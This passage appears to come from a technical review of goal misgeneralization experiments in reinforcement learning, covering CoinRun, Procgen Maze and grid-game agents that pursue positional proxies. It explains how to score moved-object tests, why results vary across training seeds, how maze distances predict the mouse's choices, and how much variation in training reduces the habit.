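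The random policy in CoinRun earned 3.28 on average. Since the coin is worth 10 and nothing else earns reward, random play reached the coin in about a third of the levels, even though the coin was in its usual place at the end. Keshari used the game's easy mode, so the chance level may differ in Armstrong and colleagues' levels, but zero would be a poor guess.

Keshari recommends measuring the random policy on the same levels and with the same evaluation code as the trained agent. The same rule should apply to the invisible-coin baseline in a moved-object test. An agent that samples its actions may wander more than a greedy one, which could change how many coins it touches. If researchers test the agent with sampling but take the baseline from greedy runs, the difference between the scores could come from how the agent chose its actions.

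The effect is probably smaller for the agents in the original CoinRun experiment. They trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, while Keshari's trained for 8 million steps on 200 levels, and the two rules give nearly the same actions once a network strongly prefers one action in each situation. Still, researchers often leave the choice to their software. Keshari examined the code behind twelve earlier Procgen projects, eleven of which tested agents on unseen levels. All eleven sampled actions for the type of agent discussed here, and nine did so without an explicit setting where the test runs.

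The random policy shows what an agent with no skill would score, which helps in deciding whether the trained agent can play at all. But an agent could beat random play by a wide margin on moved-coin levels just by running right competently. The invisible-coin baseline shows what a skilled agent would score without responding to the coin.

### How to score the test

A single success rate also hides the different ways of failing. Suppose two agents each collect the coin in 55 of 100 test levels. One reaches the far right without the coin in the other 45 levels, and the other dies in all 45. They have the same score, but only one has shown a positional habit. It helps to record the outcome of each level separately:

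| What happens in the level | How to count it |
|---|---|
| The agent leaves its usual route and reaches the object | Evidence of target pursuit, after subtracting the accident rate |
| The agent reaches the object on its usual route | Uninformative |
| The agent reaches the usual place and misses the object | Evidence of a positional habit |
| The agent dies or gets stuck somewhere else | Capability failure |
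| No route leads to the object | Leave out |

Researchers need to define "stuck" by where the agent is. A CoinRun agent that jumps against the right-hand wall until time runs out has stalled in one sense, but it has competently reached the place where the coin used to be. An agent blocked by monsters near the start has not reached it. Langosco and colleagues count an agent as stuck only if it neither gets the coin nor reaches the end of the level.

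They measured deaths and stalls on the training levels, where the coin is usually at the end, and misses on the levels with moved coins, so the two rates can't be added to give a total. Measuring deaths on the training levels avoids making the agent look safer than it is, since a coin halfway along a test level can end the episode before the agent meets the later dangers. Reporting deaths and stalls on the moved-coin levels as well would show how many runs ended before the agent showed where it was going.

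Levels where the agent cannot reach the object lower every agent's score, including that of an agent that pursues the object perfectly. Langosco and colleagues avoided such levels by placing the coin only where the agent could reach it. In *Cheese in the Corner*, randomly placed walls cut the mouse off from the moved cheese in about 7 per cent of levels, or about 18 in a test batch of 256, so a perfect mouse would collect the cheese in about 93 per cent of levels.

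In a small grid, a program can find the shortest route in each level and remove levels with no route. Abdel Sadek and colleagues wrote such a program for a different purpose, to calculate the best possible return in each level. This return is γ^(d−1) when the shortest route takes d steps and zero when no route exists.

Where an exact solution is out of reach, agents trained entirely on moved positions can supply the maximum. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use them in this way, as a guide to the highest return a mouse could be expected to earn on their test levels. If c is the success rate of these agents, the correction for accidents becomes

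p = (r − q) / (c − q)

An agent that does no better than the accident rate then scores 0, and one that does as well as the agents trained on moved positions scores 1. If those agents trained for too short a time, the maximum, c, will be too low and p will be too high.

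## What does it mean when an agent reaches the object in only some levels?

Even after researchers subtract accidental pickups, many agents have a success rate well above zero and well below 100 per cent. An average rate of 70 per cent may mean that each trained agent reaches the moved object in 70 per cent of levels, or that 70 per cent of separately trained agents reach it in every level while the others never do. Researchers need to report a rate for each agent to distinguish these cases.

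The best-studied partial success is a single maze network that reached the cheese in about seven out of ten informative mazes. It did so more often when the cheese was close to the mouse and to the corner where the cheese had been during training. Researchers disagree about whether this network has several goals that depend on the situation, or one fixed set of values that takes distance into account.

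### Two proportions behind one average

Suppose researchers train ten agents identically except for the random seed that sets the starting weights, then run each agent in 100 levels that distinguish target pursuit from a positional habit.

| | Scores of the ten agents, out of 100 | Average | Likely score of an eleventh agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | All ten score 70 | 70 | About 70 |
| Group B | Seven score 100, three score 0 | 70 | Either 100 or 0 |

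Every agent in group A follows the object in some levels but not others, so researchers need to find out how those levels differ. Each agent in group B is consistent, so researchers need to explain why the same training produced different habits. A developer could test the agents in group B and discard the three that ignore the object, but testing would not turn up a better agent in group A.

The groups also differ in how precise the average is. In group A, the 1,000 runs are independent, so the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1000), or about 1.4 percentage points. In group B, all the runs of one agent come out the same, so there are only ten independent observations. The standard deviation of the ten scores is about 48 points, which gives a standard error of 48/√10, or about 15 points. Only training more agents would reduce this error, because running each agent in more levels would add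 no independent observations.

A single agent's score is similarly ambiguous if the agent samples its actions. An agent that takes the cheese in 70 of 100 mazes may have a 70 per cent chance of taking it in every maze, or it may always take it in those 70 and never in the other 30. Running the agent many times in each maze would show which is true.

A useful report gives the number of training seeds, how often each agent reached the object, the number of levels and the rule for placing the object. Published work rarely gives all of these. Langosco and colleagues say that their agents behaved consistently across several training seeds, but they trained only one maze network for each of their fifteen training regions. Brown and Young recorded choices separately for each of 298 maze agents, but used a single seed for each agent.

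### The network trained on the top-right block

The maze network had trained with the cheese anywhere in the top-right five-by-five block. After the filtering described earlier, Mini and colleagues had 5,239 of their 10,000 mazes left, and the mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them.

The figure of 71.4 per cent is for one agent and does not predict how often another network would get the cheese after the same training. One member of the group retrained networks of the same design and saw similar behaviour, which suggests that the mixed pattern is not due to one particular set of starting weights. A rate for each retrained network would show how much the figure varies.

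The filter greatly affects the score. If the mouse had got the cheese in all 4,761 discarded mazes, which include those with the cheese on the way to the corner, its rate over all 10,000 would have been about 85 per cent. The filtered figure is a better guide to what the mouse does when it has to choose between the cheese and the corner.

Mini and colleagues earlier reported a success rate of 69.1 per cent. They fitted a statistical model to 8,000 mazes and checked it on another 2,000, all with a decision square. They apparently also included mazes with the cheese inside the training block, where the network nearly always succeeds. Removing those mazes should lower the success rate, so the extra filter does not explain why the later figure is higher. Chance might explain the gap of 2.3 points, which is about 1.9 standard errors if 69.1 per cent refers to the 2,000 checking mazes.

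The choice of test positions matters much more. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* (2023) tested the same network on 1,000 mazes of 15 by 15 squares with the cheese exactly in the bottom-right corner, and the network found it in about 40 per cent of them. In 25-by-25 mazes with the cheese in that corner, its success rate was extremely low. One network can therefore score 71 per cent, 40 per cent or close to zero, depending on where the cheese is and how big the maze is.

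### Three distances

Mini and colleagues wanted to know whether features of the maze predicted whether the mouse would take the cheese. If the mouse were equally likely to take it in every maze, no feature would help, and the best strategy would be to always predict "gets the cheese", which is right 71.4 per cent of the time.

The researchers measured both path distance, which is the number of steps the mouse has to walk, and straight-line distance, which ignores the walls. Cheese just behind a wall may be two squares away in a straight line but fourteen steps away on foot. They applied both measures to five pairs of landmarks, such as the cheese and the decision square, and added the distance from the cheese to the bottom-left corner of the game grid, which made eleven candidate variables.

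Tested one at a time, six of the eleven predicted the choice better than the baseline. The best reached 77.5 per cent accuracy. Three of the six gave consistent results when the researchers combined them in different ways:

- **Steps from the decision square to the cheese.** This is how far the mouse must walk to the cheese once the two routes part.
- **Straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese.** This is how far apart they are in the picture.
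- **Straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square.** This is how far the cheese is from the corner of the training block.

For all three, a longer distance went with a lower chance that the mouse got the cheese.

### How the prediction works

The researchers used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability:

z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃

P(gets the cheese) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

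x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the three distances, and b₀ to b₃ are weights fitted to the observed outcomes. A negative weight means that a longer distance lowers the probability that the agent gets the cheese. In a made-up example with one distance, z = 2 − 0.2x. Cheese 5 steps away gives z = 1 and a probability of 73 per cent, and cheese 15 steps away gives z = −1 and 27 per cent. The model predicts that the agent gets the cheese whenever the probability is above one half.

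The researchers fitted the regression weights on 80 per cent of the mazes and tested the predictions on the other 20 per cent, repeating this with ten random splits. They used a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful variables towards zero. With the three distances, the regression was right in 82.4 per cent of mazes, compared with 71.4 per cent for the baseline, so the distances remove a little over a third of the baseline's errors.

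This shows that the mouse's choice depends on the maze. The remaining errors may come from features the model leaves out or from randomness in the mouse's moves, and one run per maze isn't enough to tell these apart.

### Overlapping predictors

The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese and the number of steps needed to reach it are hard to separate because when one is large, the other usually is too. Their correlation is 0.886, where 1 would mean that either determines the other exactly. When predictors are this correlated, a regression can divide their joint effect between them almost arbitrarily, and even the sign of a weight can be misleading.

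To measure the problem, the researchers calculated variance inflation factors, which show how much overlap with the other variables increases the uncertainty of a weight. A value of 1 means no overlap, and they treated values above 4 as a warning. With all six useful variables in the model, the two distances from the decision square to the cheese had values a little above 5. The distances from the cheese to the top-right square and to the top-right block had values of about 108, because they are almost the same.

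They therefore put little trust in the size of the weights and checked whether the signs were stable. They fitted the six-variable model on 2,000 random splits, and only the weights on the three distances listed above kept the same sign every time. Adding the other three variables raised the accuracy only to 84.1 per cent.

Dropping one distance at a time shows how much each contributes:

| Distances in the model | Accuracy |
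|---|---|
| All three | 82.4% |
| Without cheese to top-right square (straight line) | 75.9% |
| Without decision square to cheese (steps) | 81.9% |
| Without decision square to cheese (straight line) | 81.7% |

The distance from the cheese to the old corner matters most. The other two factors are largely interchangeable, so dropping either one makes little difference.

The separate effect of straight-line distance to the cheese is the weakest result. When Mini and colleagues repeated the analysis on a second batch of 10,000 runs, this variable no longer helped in some of the regressions, and they did not know why. They also fitted the same model to thirteen networks with training regions from 3 by 3 to 15 by 15, using about 550 mazes for each. The weight for straight-line distance was zero for three networks and positive for one, while the weights for the other two distances were negative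 for all thirteen.

### Editing mazes by hand

A regression finds correlations, so the group also edited mazes by hand to change one distance at a time. In one pair of mazes, they lengthened the path from the decision square to the cheese without changing the straight-line distance from that square to the cheese or to the corner. The mouse became far less likely to head for the cheese.

These tests measured the probability that the mouse's first move was towards the cheese, because the rate of reaching the cheese could mislead. A mouse that samples its actions has more chances to go wrong on a long route, so it would reach distant cheese less often even if it headed for near and distant cheese equally often.

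The edits are evidence that path distance has a real effect. Edits that changed only the straight-line distance to the cheese were harder to make, and their results were mixed.

Two other mazes show the influence of the old corner. In one, the mouse took a four-square detour to pick up cheese on its way to the top right. In the other, it did not take a two-square detour, although the cheese was nearer to the mouse by both measures. Mini and colleagues attribute the difference to the cheese's distance from the top-right corner.

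### One set of values with discounting

The simplest explanation is that the mouse has a fixed value for the cheese, C, and a fixed value for the corner, K, and discounts both by the number of steps needed to reach them. If the cheese is a steps from the decision square and the corner is b steps away, the mouse should choose the cheese when

γᵃC > γᵇK

which is the same as

a − b < ln(C/K) / ln(1/γ)

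The discount factor γ was 0.999 in training. If the corner is worth 1 per cent more than the cheese, the mouse should go for the cheese only when it is at least 10 steps closer than the corner. If the cheese is worth twice as much as the corner, the mouse should accept up to 692 extra steps to reach it, so it would always choose the cheese, since even the largest mazes have only 625 squares. With such weak discounting, distance would matter only if the two values were almost equal. But the trained network might behave as if it discounted more steeply, since nothing forces its behaviour to match the training γ.

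The inequality measures distance only in steps. Imagine two mazes in which the cheese is 10 steps away and the corner is 30. In one, the cheese is at the end of a straight corridor. In the other, it is behind a wall, two squares away in a straight line. A mouse with fixed values and discounting should make the same choice in both. If the mouse takes the cheese more often when the cheese is close in a straight line, fixed values and discounting alone can't explain its behaviour.

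The inequality also omits the distance between the cheese and the old corner. That distance had the strongest effect in the regression, so this is better evidence against the simplest model than the less reliable effect of straight-line distance to the cheese.

One finding in the first analysis looked more like discounting. Mini and colleagues reached 83.3 per cent accuracy there with four predictors, the fourth being the distance from the decision square to the corner. The mouse was more likely to get the cheese when the corner was farther away. This surprised them, but a reader pointed out that it makes sense if a distant corner is less attractive, just as distant cheese is. The inequality implies the same, because a larger b favours the cheese. But the distance to the corner, whether in steps or in a straight line, did not predict better than the baseline on its own, and the researchers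 later judged the effect to be a statistical artefact.

### Several goals that depend on the situation

The group prefers an explanation from shard theory, which describes a trained agent as a collection of influences on its decisions, each active in certain situations. On this account, one influence in the network draws the mouse towards cheese and another draws it towards the top right. The cheese influence is strongest in situations like those where the mouse earned reward, with the cheese nearby and close to the top-right corner. The effects of nearness to the cheese and to the corner both fit this account.

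The training regime gives some support to the idea. When the cheese is always in the corner square, training can't favour going to the cheese over going to the corner. When the cheese can be anywhere in a five-by-five block, a mouse that always went to the corner square would miss most of the cheese. A commenter on the group's first account concluded that the network must have learned several goals, some of which would not maximise the training reward on their own.

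A single rule, to head for the top-right region and take the cheese once it is close, could also have earned full reward in training. *Exploring Shard-like Behavior*, a 2024 analysis of the same network, starts from a similar hypothesis. In its empty-maze experiment, described earlier, cheese changed the mouse's tendencies only in the squares around it. Another experiment put the cheese in the bottom-left corner of an empty 15-by-15 maze and moved the mouse away from it along the diagonal. The cheese's effect on the network's later layers was strongest when the mouse was next to it and had faded considerably by about four squares away.

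This supports the idea that the cheese matters mainly at short range, but it does not show whether the number of steps or the straight-line distance is responsible. Without walls, the two grow together along the diagonal, so a steep discount would make the cheese's influence fade in much the same way as an effect of straight-line distance would.

### A more elaborate set of values

The group also suggested a single set of values that could explain the two best-supported effects, the number of steps to the cheese and the distance from the cheese to the corner. It has four parts:

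- On every turn, the mouse gains a value that is larger the closer it is to the top-right corner.
- Being on the same square as the cheese adds a fixed value.
- The mouse does not know that reaching the cheese ends the episode.
- The mouse discounts later gains.

A mouse that values being near the corner loses some of that value when it detours to the cheese. It loses more when the cheese is many steps away, because the detour takes more turns, and when the cheese is far from the corner, because each of those turns is worth less. It loses little when the cheese is close to the corner. This assumes the mouse doesn't know that taking the cheese ends the episode. If it did, it would also count the loss of all its later turns near the corner.

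The group was somewhat sceptical that a model like this would predict behaviour in individual mazes well, but said it deserved a fair test. The model leaves out any separate effect of straight-line distance to the cheese, so its set of values needs another term unless that effect is an artefact.

The disagreement is partly about which description is more useful. Researchers can fit almost any behaviour with a complicated enough set of values, so a good fit alone would not show that the mouse has a single goal. The group argues that several influences with simple triggers may describe the behaviour more briefly and naturally than one function with odd terms for distance.

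The statistics also describe only one choice in each maze, so they can't show whether the mouse's priorities change as it moves, a limitation the group acknowledges. A mouse with fixed values should rank destinations the same way wherever it stands, apart from the effects of distance that those values include. Testing this would require starting the mouse from many squares in the same maze, without moving the cheese or walls.

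Straight-line distance could also matter for reasons other than goals. The network's layers pass information between neighbouring areas of the picture, so it may connect the mouse's position to nearby cheese more easily than to distant cheese. Some of its internal channels track the cheese, so the network is unlikely to be simply failing to detect it. But a mouse with one fixed goal and a limited ability to plan a route could still look as if its goal depended on distance.

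### Would a stronger learner always find the cheese?

A commenter on the group's statistics argued that the network was too weak to support general conclusions. They predicted that more capable learners would look increasingly like agents that simply find the cheese, and that describing their behavior as the result of several influences would then add little.

A member of the group replied that the network was not weak for this task. It had trained until it got the cheese in nearly every episode, and a version with a quarter as many channels in each layer also learned to get it every time. Another commenter was more concerned about the simplicity of the training task than about the network's size.

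The critic then proposed testing DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains its policy using a learned model of its environment, and expected it to get the cheese in more than 69 per cent of test mazes after the same training. They offered even odds that it would exceed 90 per cent and gave about a 20 per cent chance that it would exceed 99 per cent. The member of the group agreed that it would learn faster, but said they would be somewhat surprised by more than 90 per cent and very surprised by more than 99 per cent. The bet apparently remains unsettled.

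The critic also predicted that a small change in the training mazes could produce an agent that only pursues the cheese. For example, the cheese could appear in 25 fixed squares scattered across the maze instead of in one block, or in both the top-right and bottom-right corners. There would be about as many training positions, but they would no longer all lie in one direction. The group member thought scattered squares might well work, but expected many other slight changes to fail, because even the network trained on a 15-by-15 region sometimes went to the top-right corner instead of the cheese.

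Other experiments support part of the critic's case. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the positional habit by placing the coin at random in only 2 per cent of training levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that training methods that look for levels where the agent scores far below the best possible were more robust than training on a fixed mix of levels, although some agents still followed the proxy goal. Both experiments showed that the choice of training levels has a large effect. Neither experiment tested the scattered squares or whether a stronger algorithm would do better on the original mazes.

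### A later test of fixed preferences

Brown and Young come closest to a large test of the single-utility idea, though they vary the objects and not the distances. They trained each agent in 8-by-8 mazes to reach objects of particular shapes and colours. For each of 276 pairs of objects, they then put both objects in each test maze and recorded which one the agent reached first over 100 episodes.

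They asked whether one fixed score per object could explain an agent's choices. In their model, the probability of choosing A over B is 1 / (1 + e^−(score A − score B)). If A's score is 1 point above B's and B's is 1 point above C's, the agent should choose A over B and B over C 73 per cent of the time each, and A over C 88 per cent of the time. No set of scores would fit an agent that usually chose A over B, B over C and C over A.

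They estimated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in the rest. The predictions were right for 89.73 per cent of those remaining pairs, compared with about half for guessing. Training had never rewarded the agents for consistent preferences between unfamiliar objects, so this is evidence that a simple ranking can describe much of what a trained agent does in new situations.

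These choice rates do not settle the argument about the cheese network, because each one averages over 100 mazes, which largely hides any effect of the objects' positions. An agent could rank red crosses above blue rings overall and still choose the ring whenever it was much closer. A further question is whether an object's value to the cheese network changes with its place in the maze. Testing this would require mazes that vary the straight-line distance to the object while keeping the number of steps the same, with separate results for each of several networks trained in the same way.

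## How much must the object's position vary during training?

The amount of variation needed differs between games. In CoinRun, agents became much better at going to the coin once 2 per cent of their training levels had a coin in a random place. In the grid game *Cheese in the Corner*, mice kept heading for the corner until about 10 per cent of the training levels had cheese elsewhere. In the Procgen mazes, the cheese's position varied across all the training levels, but only within a block at the top right, and the mouse still relied on location until the block was quite large.

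Researchers have varied the position in two ways. In some experiments the object stays in its usual place in most levels and can be anywhere in the rest, and researchers change the share of unusual levels. In others the object moves in every level but stays within a limited region, and researchers change the size of the region. A positional habit can survive the first kind of training when unusual levels are rare, because the agent loses very little reward by following it. A slightly broader habit, such as going to the top-right area and looking for the cheese there, can survive the second kind when the region is small, because the agent may lose no reward at all.

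### Random coins in a small share of levels

Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents, varying how often the coin was placed at random. They tested all of them on levels with randomly placed coins and counted how often each agent missed the coin and ran on to the end. Agents trained with random coins in 2 per cent of levels missed the coin far less often than agents trained only with the coin at the end. Larger shares reduced the misses further, so 2 per cent did not remove the habit completely. With 100,000 training levels, 2 per cent is 2,000 levels.

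Unlike the agents in the original test, these agents had already seen randomly placed coins in training. The result is therefore evidence that training can make use of a few unusual levels, but not that an agent will follow a coin to positions it has never seen.

The experiment tested no shares between 0 and 2 per cent, so it does not show how few random coins would have been enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied much smaller shares in three grid games of their own.

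### Three grid games

All three games take place on a 13-by-13 grid with randomly placed walls. A mouse moves up, down, left or right for at most 128 steps. Each game has two level generators, one for usual levels and one for unusual levels. Pursuing the proxy goal also earns most or all of the reward in usual levels, but mostly does not in unusual ones.

| Game | Usual levels | Unusual levels | Proxy goal |
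|---|---|---|---|
| *Cheese in the Corner* | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese on any open square | Reach the corner |
| *Cheese on a Dish* | Cheese and dish together on a random square | Cheese and dish on separate random squares | Reach the dish |
| *Keys and Chests* | 3 keys and 10 chests | 10 keys and 3 chests | Collect keys |

Only *Cheese in the Corner* tests for a positional habit. In *Cheese on a Dish*, the cheese's position varies from level to level, but the cheese usually lies on a dish, so the mouse could learn to follow the dish rather than the cheese. Touching either one ends the episode, so a mouse that goes to the dish when the two are apart gets no reward.

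In *Keys and Chests*, only opening a chest earns reward, and each chest uses up a key. Picking up every key is a good plan when keys are scarce, but with ten keys and three chests, most of that effort is wasted. These two games still show how much the necessary share depends on the misleading clue.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents on mixtures in which 0.001 to 10 per cent of levels were unusual. For comparison, they also trained some agents on no unusual levels and others on only unusual levels. They used PPO and a network without memory, as Langosco and colleagues had done, and trained for 200 million steps in the two cheese games and 400 million in *Keys and Chests*. The agents received newly generated levels throughout training instead of a fixed set.

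They ran each trained agent on 256 unusual levels and averaged the return over several training seeds. Ordinary training, which draws levels from a fixed mixture, gave these results:

- In *Cheese in the Corner* and *Keys and Chests*, agents followed the proxy goal until the share of unusual levels reached about 10 per cent.
- In *Cheese on a Dish*, agents followed the cheese from a share of about 1 per cent.

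The largest share they tried below 100 per cent was 10 per cent, so the evidence that smaller shares fail to remove the habit is firmer than the evidence that the habit ends at exactly 10 per cent.

The low scores below these thresholds do not come from a general lack of skill. In *Cheese on a Dish*, as in the corner game, the agents still scored highly on the usual levels and reached the proxy goal on the unusual ones. In *Keys and Chests*, the researchers measured the average number of keys the mouse carried. The unusual levels have at most three chests, so a mouse with more than three keys has collected too many.

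In *Keys and Chests*, agents trained only on unusual levels did worse on levels with few keys and many chests, which they had not trained on. The two kinds of level call for somewhat different behaviour, so a developer who wants good results on both needs to train on both.

### Where in the maze does the mouse fail?

An average over 256 levels does not show which cheese positions lead to low returns. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore took one maze from *Cheese in the Corner*, kept its walls and the mouse's starting square, and moved the cheese to every other open square in turn to make 122 levels. They ran each agent for 512 steps in each level and coloured each square by the average return when the cheese was there.

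The colours depend almost entirely on whether the mouse got the cheese, and very little on how quickly it did. With γ = 0.999, reaching cheese 20 steps away gives a return of 0.999¹⁹, or about 0.98, while never reaching it gives 0.

As the share of unusual levels rose, the mouse collected the cheese from a larger part of the grid, so the habit did not disappear all at once. Some agents also had what the researchers call blind spots, positions where they failed even though they had learned to reach the cheese in many other places. A developer who tests only a few positions could miss them.

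Each map shows one agent in one maze, using the first of eight training seeds for every setting, so a blind spot may be specific to that network or maze layout. The overall trend is more reliable because it agrees with the averages over many levels and seeds.

### Why a few unusual levels may not be enough

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a theorem that explains how a habit can survive training on levels that count against it. It uses four quantities:

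- α is the share of training levels that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy goal.
- β is the share of such levels at test time, and it is larger than α.
- C is the minimum gap, in each of those levels, between the best possible return and the return of some policy that pursues the proxy goal as well as possible.
- ε is the gap that training may leave between the agent's average return and the best possible average. Perfect training has ε = 0.

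Returns in each level lie between 0 and 1. By Theorem 1, if α ≤ ε, some policy has an average training return within ε of the best but pursues the proxy goal perfectly at test time, where its return falls more than βC short of the best possible.

The proof constructs such a policy. In *Cheese in the Corner*, the policy goes to the corner in every level. When the cheese is in the corner, this is also the best way to get it, so the policy loses nothing. In the other levels it can lose at most 1, because no return exceeds 1. The average loss over all training levels is therefore at most α, which is no larger than ε.

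Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1 per cent of training levels, and ignore discounting. Suppose also that every level is solvable and the mouse never picks up cheese by accident. A mouse that always gets the cheese has an average return of 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner has

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99

The two mice's average training scores differ by only 0.01, so if training stops when the agent is within 0.02 of the best possible average, it can end with the corner policy. But when the researchers test both mice on levels where the cheese is always away from the corner, the mouse that goes to the cheese scores 1 and the mouse that goes to the corner scores 0.

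When α = 0, the corner policy loses nothing in training, so the theorem holds even if training is perfect. This was the case in the original moved-object experiment, where the object never left its usual place during training.

The theorem shows only that the bad policy is possible. It doesn't account for inductive biases, so it can't predict which policy a particular network will learn. A network that learns to follow cheese more easily than to go to corners might pursue the cheese even without training on any unusual levels.

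A share above ε does not guarantee success either, because following the proxy may cost less than 1 in each unusual level. If the average cost is L, the habit is within the training tolerance whenever

αL ≤ ε

With ε = 0.02 and L = 0.5, a habit could survive even if it reduced the return in 4 per cent of training levels. Developers would have to estimate ε by training agents, because it measures how close a particular algorithm gets to the best possible return in a particular game.

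### How often does training meet an unusual level?

In each training round, the grid agents played 256 copies of the game for 128 steps each, and the algorithm then updated the network. If every copy starts a new level each round, 200 million steps contain about 1.56 million levels. The table gives the expected number of unusual levels.

| Share of unusual levels | Expected per round | Rounds with none | Expected over 200 million steps | Greatest average loss |
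|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25.6 | Almost none | 156,000 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 2.6 | 8% | 15,600 | 0.01 |
| 0.1% | 0.26 | 77% | 1,560 | 0.001 |
| 0.01% | 0.026 | 97% | 156 | 0.0001 |
| 0.001% | 0.0026 | 99.7% | 16 | 0.00001 |

If 0.1 per cent of levels are unusual, more than three rounds in four contain none. Every update in those rounds uses only levels where going to the corner earns the full reward. When an unusual level comes up, it is one of 256, and its effect on the update is small compared with that of the others.

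The number of unusual levels does not by itself determine whether an agent learns to pursue the object. When 1 per cent of training levels were unusual, the agents in *Cheese in the Corner* and *Cheese on a Dish* both met about 15,600 of them. With ordinary training, that was enough for the mouse to learn to follow the cheese instead of the dish, but not enough for it to learn to follow the cheese instead of going to the corner.

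Longer training should help, since it gives the algorithm more unusual levels and more time to remove small losses. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in *Cheese on a Dish*, where ordinary training had already worked best, by extending it from 200 million to 1.5 billion steps. They used three seeds and tested the agents every 100 million steps. When 0.1 per cent of levels were unusual, the agents gradually stopped following the dish. At lower shares the extra training brought diminishing returns, and after 1.5 billion steps ordinary training was still less reliable than most methods that select levels adaptively were after 200 million.

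The table helps to explain this. With a 0.1 per cent share, 1.5 billion steps contain about 11,700 unusual levels, close to the 15,600 in 200 million steps at 1 per cent. At 0.01 per cent, 1.5 billion steps contain only about 1,200. So in this game, longer training seems to have worked partly as a substitute for a larger share, though it takes more compute. A developer who already knows which levels are unusual can add more of them instead.

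### When the cheese moves only within a region

In Procgen, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random inside a square block in the top-right corner of each training maze. They trained separate agents with blocks from 1 to 16 squares wide, then tested them with the cheese anywhere in the maze. Scores improved as the block grew, but the agents kept using location as a proxy until the block was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising because the corner was no longer a perfect guide to the cheese.

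Even a 15-by-15 block did not remove the influence of location. Mini and colleagues compared networks trained with blocks from 3 to 15 squares wide, and in all of them the mouse was less likely to get cheese that was farther from the training corner.

How much the cheese's position varied in training depended on both the width of the block and the size of the maze. In the largest mazes, which have 625 squares, a five-by-five block covers 4 per cent of the area and a 15-by-15 block covers 36 per cent. But a 15-by-15 block covers the whole of any maze up to 15 squares wide. The agent trained with that block therefore saw some mazes with no restriction on the cheese's position, as well as larger ones where the cheese never appeared in the bottom-left part.

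Moving the cheese in every level removes the habit of going to the corner square. As with the five-by-five network, though, it still rewards a mouse that heads for the block and takes the cheese once it is near. The next table compares the two regimes, again ignoring discounting and accidental pickups.

| Policy | Cheese in the corner in 99% of levels and anywhere in 1% | Cheese always inside a small top-right block |
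|---|---|---|
| Go to the corner square | Loses at most 0.01 | Misses most of the cheese |
| Go to the block, then take the cheese | Loses at most 0.01 | Loses little or nothing |
| Go to the cheese | Loses nothing | Loses nothing |

In the theorem's terms, the small block gives α close to 1 for the narrow goal "reach the corner square", but close to 0 for the broader goal "go to the top-right area and find the cheese there". More training on the same levels would not change this, because the broader habit already earns almost all the reward. Spreading even a few cheeses over the whole maze gives some evidence against both habits, though it may be too weak.

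This also suggests why a large block eventually works. The mazes have no loops, so a mouse that passes the entrance to a side passage can end up a long way from cheese that looked close in the picture. When the block is small, heading for the top right nearly always brings the mouse to the part of the maze that holds the cheese. In a large block, the route to the cheese often leaves the route to the corner early, and a mouse that misses the turning loses time or the whole reward. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment did not test it separately.

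Abdel Sadek and colleagues combined the two regimes in *Cheese in the Corner*. Most training levels had the cheese in the corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere in a block around the corner. They tried block widths of up to 13 squares, which covers the whole grid. Agents given ordinary training scored poorly at every width.

The size of the block may still matter. Ordinary training failed even when the block was the whole grid, so the unusual levels were already too rare for it to work, and making the block smaller could hardly improve the result. A clearer test would move the cheese in every level of this game and vary only the size of the block.

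### Why was a fifth of the level enough in CoinRun?

Shah and colleagues also varied the object's position within a region, and found that a small region was enough in CoinRun. They trained agents with the coin in the rightmost 20 per cent of the level, and these agents collected the coin wherever it was placed at test time. Shah and colleagues also published videos in which such an agent picks up coins throughout the level while still dodging monsters and obstacles.

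The coin's position changed in steps of 10 per cent of the level's length, so a coin in the rightmost 20 per cent was equally likely to be at 80, 90 or 100 per cent. Only three positions were enough, but the coin was short of the end in about two thirds of the training levels. An agent that ran past it to the end would have failed often, which makes this a much stronger correction than randomly placed coins in 2 per cent of levels.

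The five-by-five block in Maze also spans a fifth of the width and height of the largest mazes, yet the network trained on it got the cheese in only 71 per cent of the informative mazes. The layout of the two games may explain much of the difference. A CoinRun agent starts at the left, and every coin lies to its right. If it learns to run right and take the coin when it comes into view, it will find coins at every position, including those it never saw in training. In Maze, a similar rule of heading for the top right and taking the cheese when it comes close fails whenever the cheese is down another branch, because no single route passes every square.

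If this is correct, the CoinRun agents may have kept their habit of moving right and added a response to the coin. The usual test can't show whether they did, because running right is a mistake only once the coin is behind the agent. Levels that start the agent in the middle, with the coin to its left, would test for the habit.

Shah and colleagues also used about 100 million training levels, a thousand times as many as Langosco and colleagues, and a network with memory. They trained with V-MPO instead of PPO and kept the best-scoring version of each of their ten agents. Any of these choices could have helped the agents learn from a narrow range of positions, so the contrast between CoinRun and Maze may not come from the layout alone.

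### Why do the thresholds differ?

The clearest evidence comes from an experiment that changed how the agent observed the game but kept the rules the same. In *Cheese on a Dish*, the network receives the level as a stack of yes/no grids, one of which marks the cheese. In the main experiments, Abdel Sadek and colleagues used six identical grids to mark the dish, so that the dish would be easier to learn from.

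With one grid instead of six, ordinary training became fairly reliable even at small shares of unusual levels. The extra grids don't change where the dish is or what earns reward, but they made agents much more likely to follow the dish. The share of unusual levels needed therefore depends on how easily the network can read each clue, as well as on how often the clue is wrong.

Three further explanations are plausible, but nobody has tested them by changing one factor at a time.

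In *Cheese on a Dish*, the target moves in every level, so the mouse learns to find its way to any square. It only needs the unusual levels to learn which of two objects to follow. In *Cheese in the Corner*, the cheese is in the same square in all the usual levels, so the mouse has to learn from the unusual levels how to locate the cheese and plan a route to it. That may take more unusual levels, which would fit the thresholds of 1 per cent for *Cheese on a Dish* and 10 per cent for *Cheese in the Corner*.

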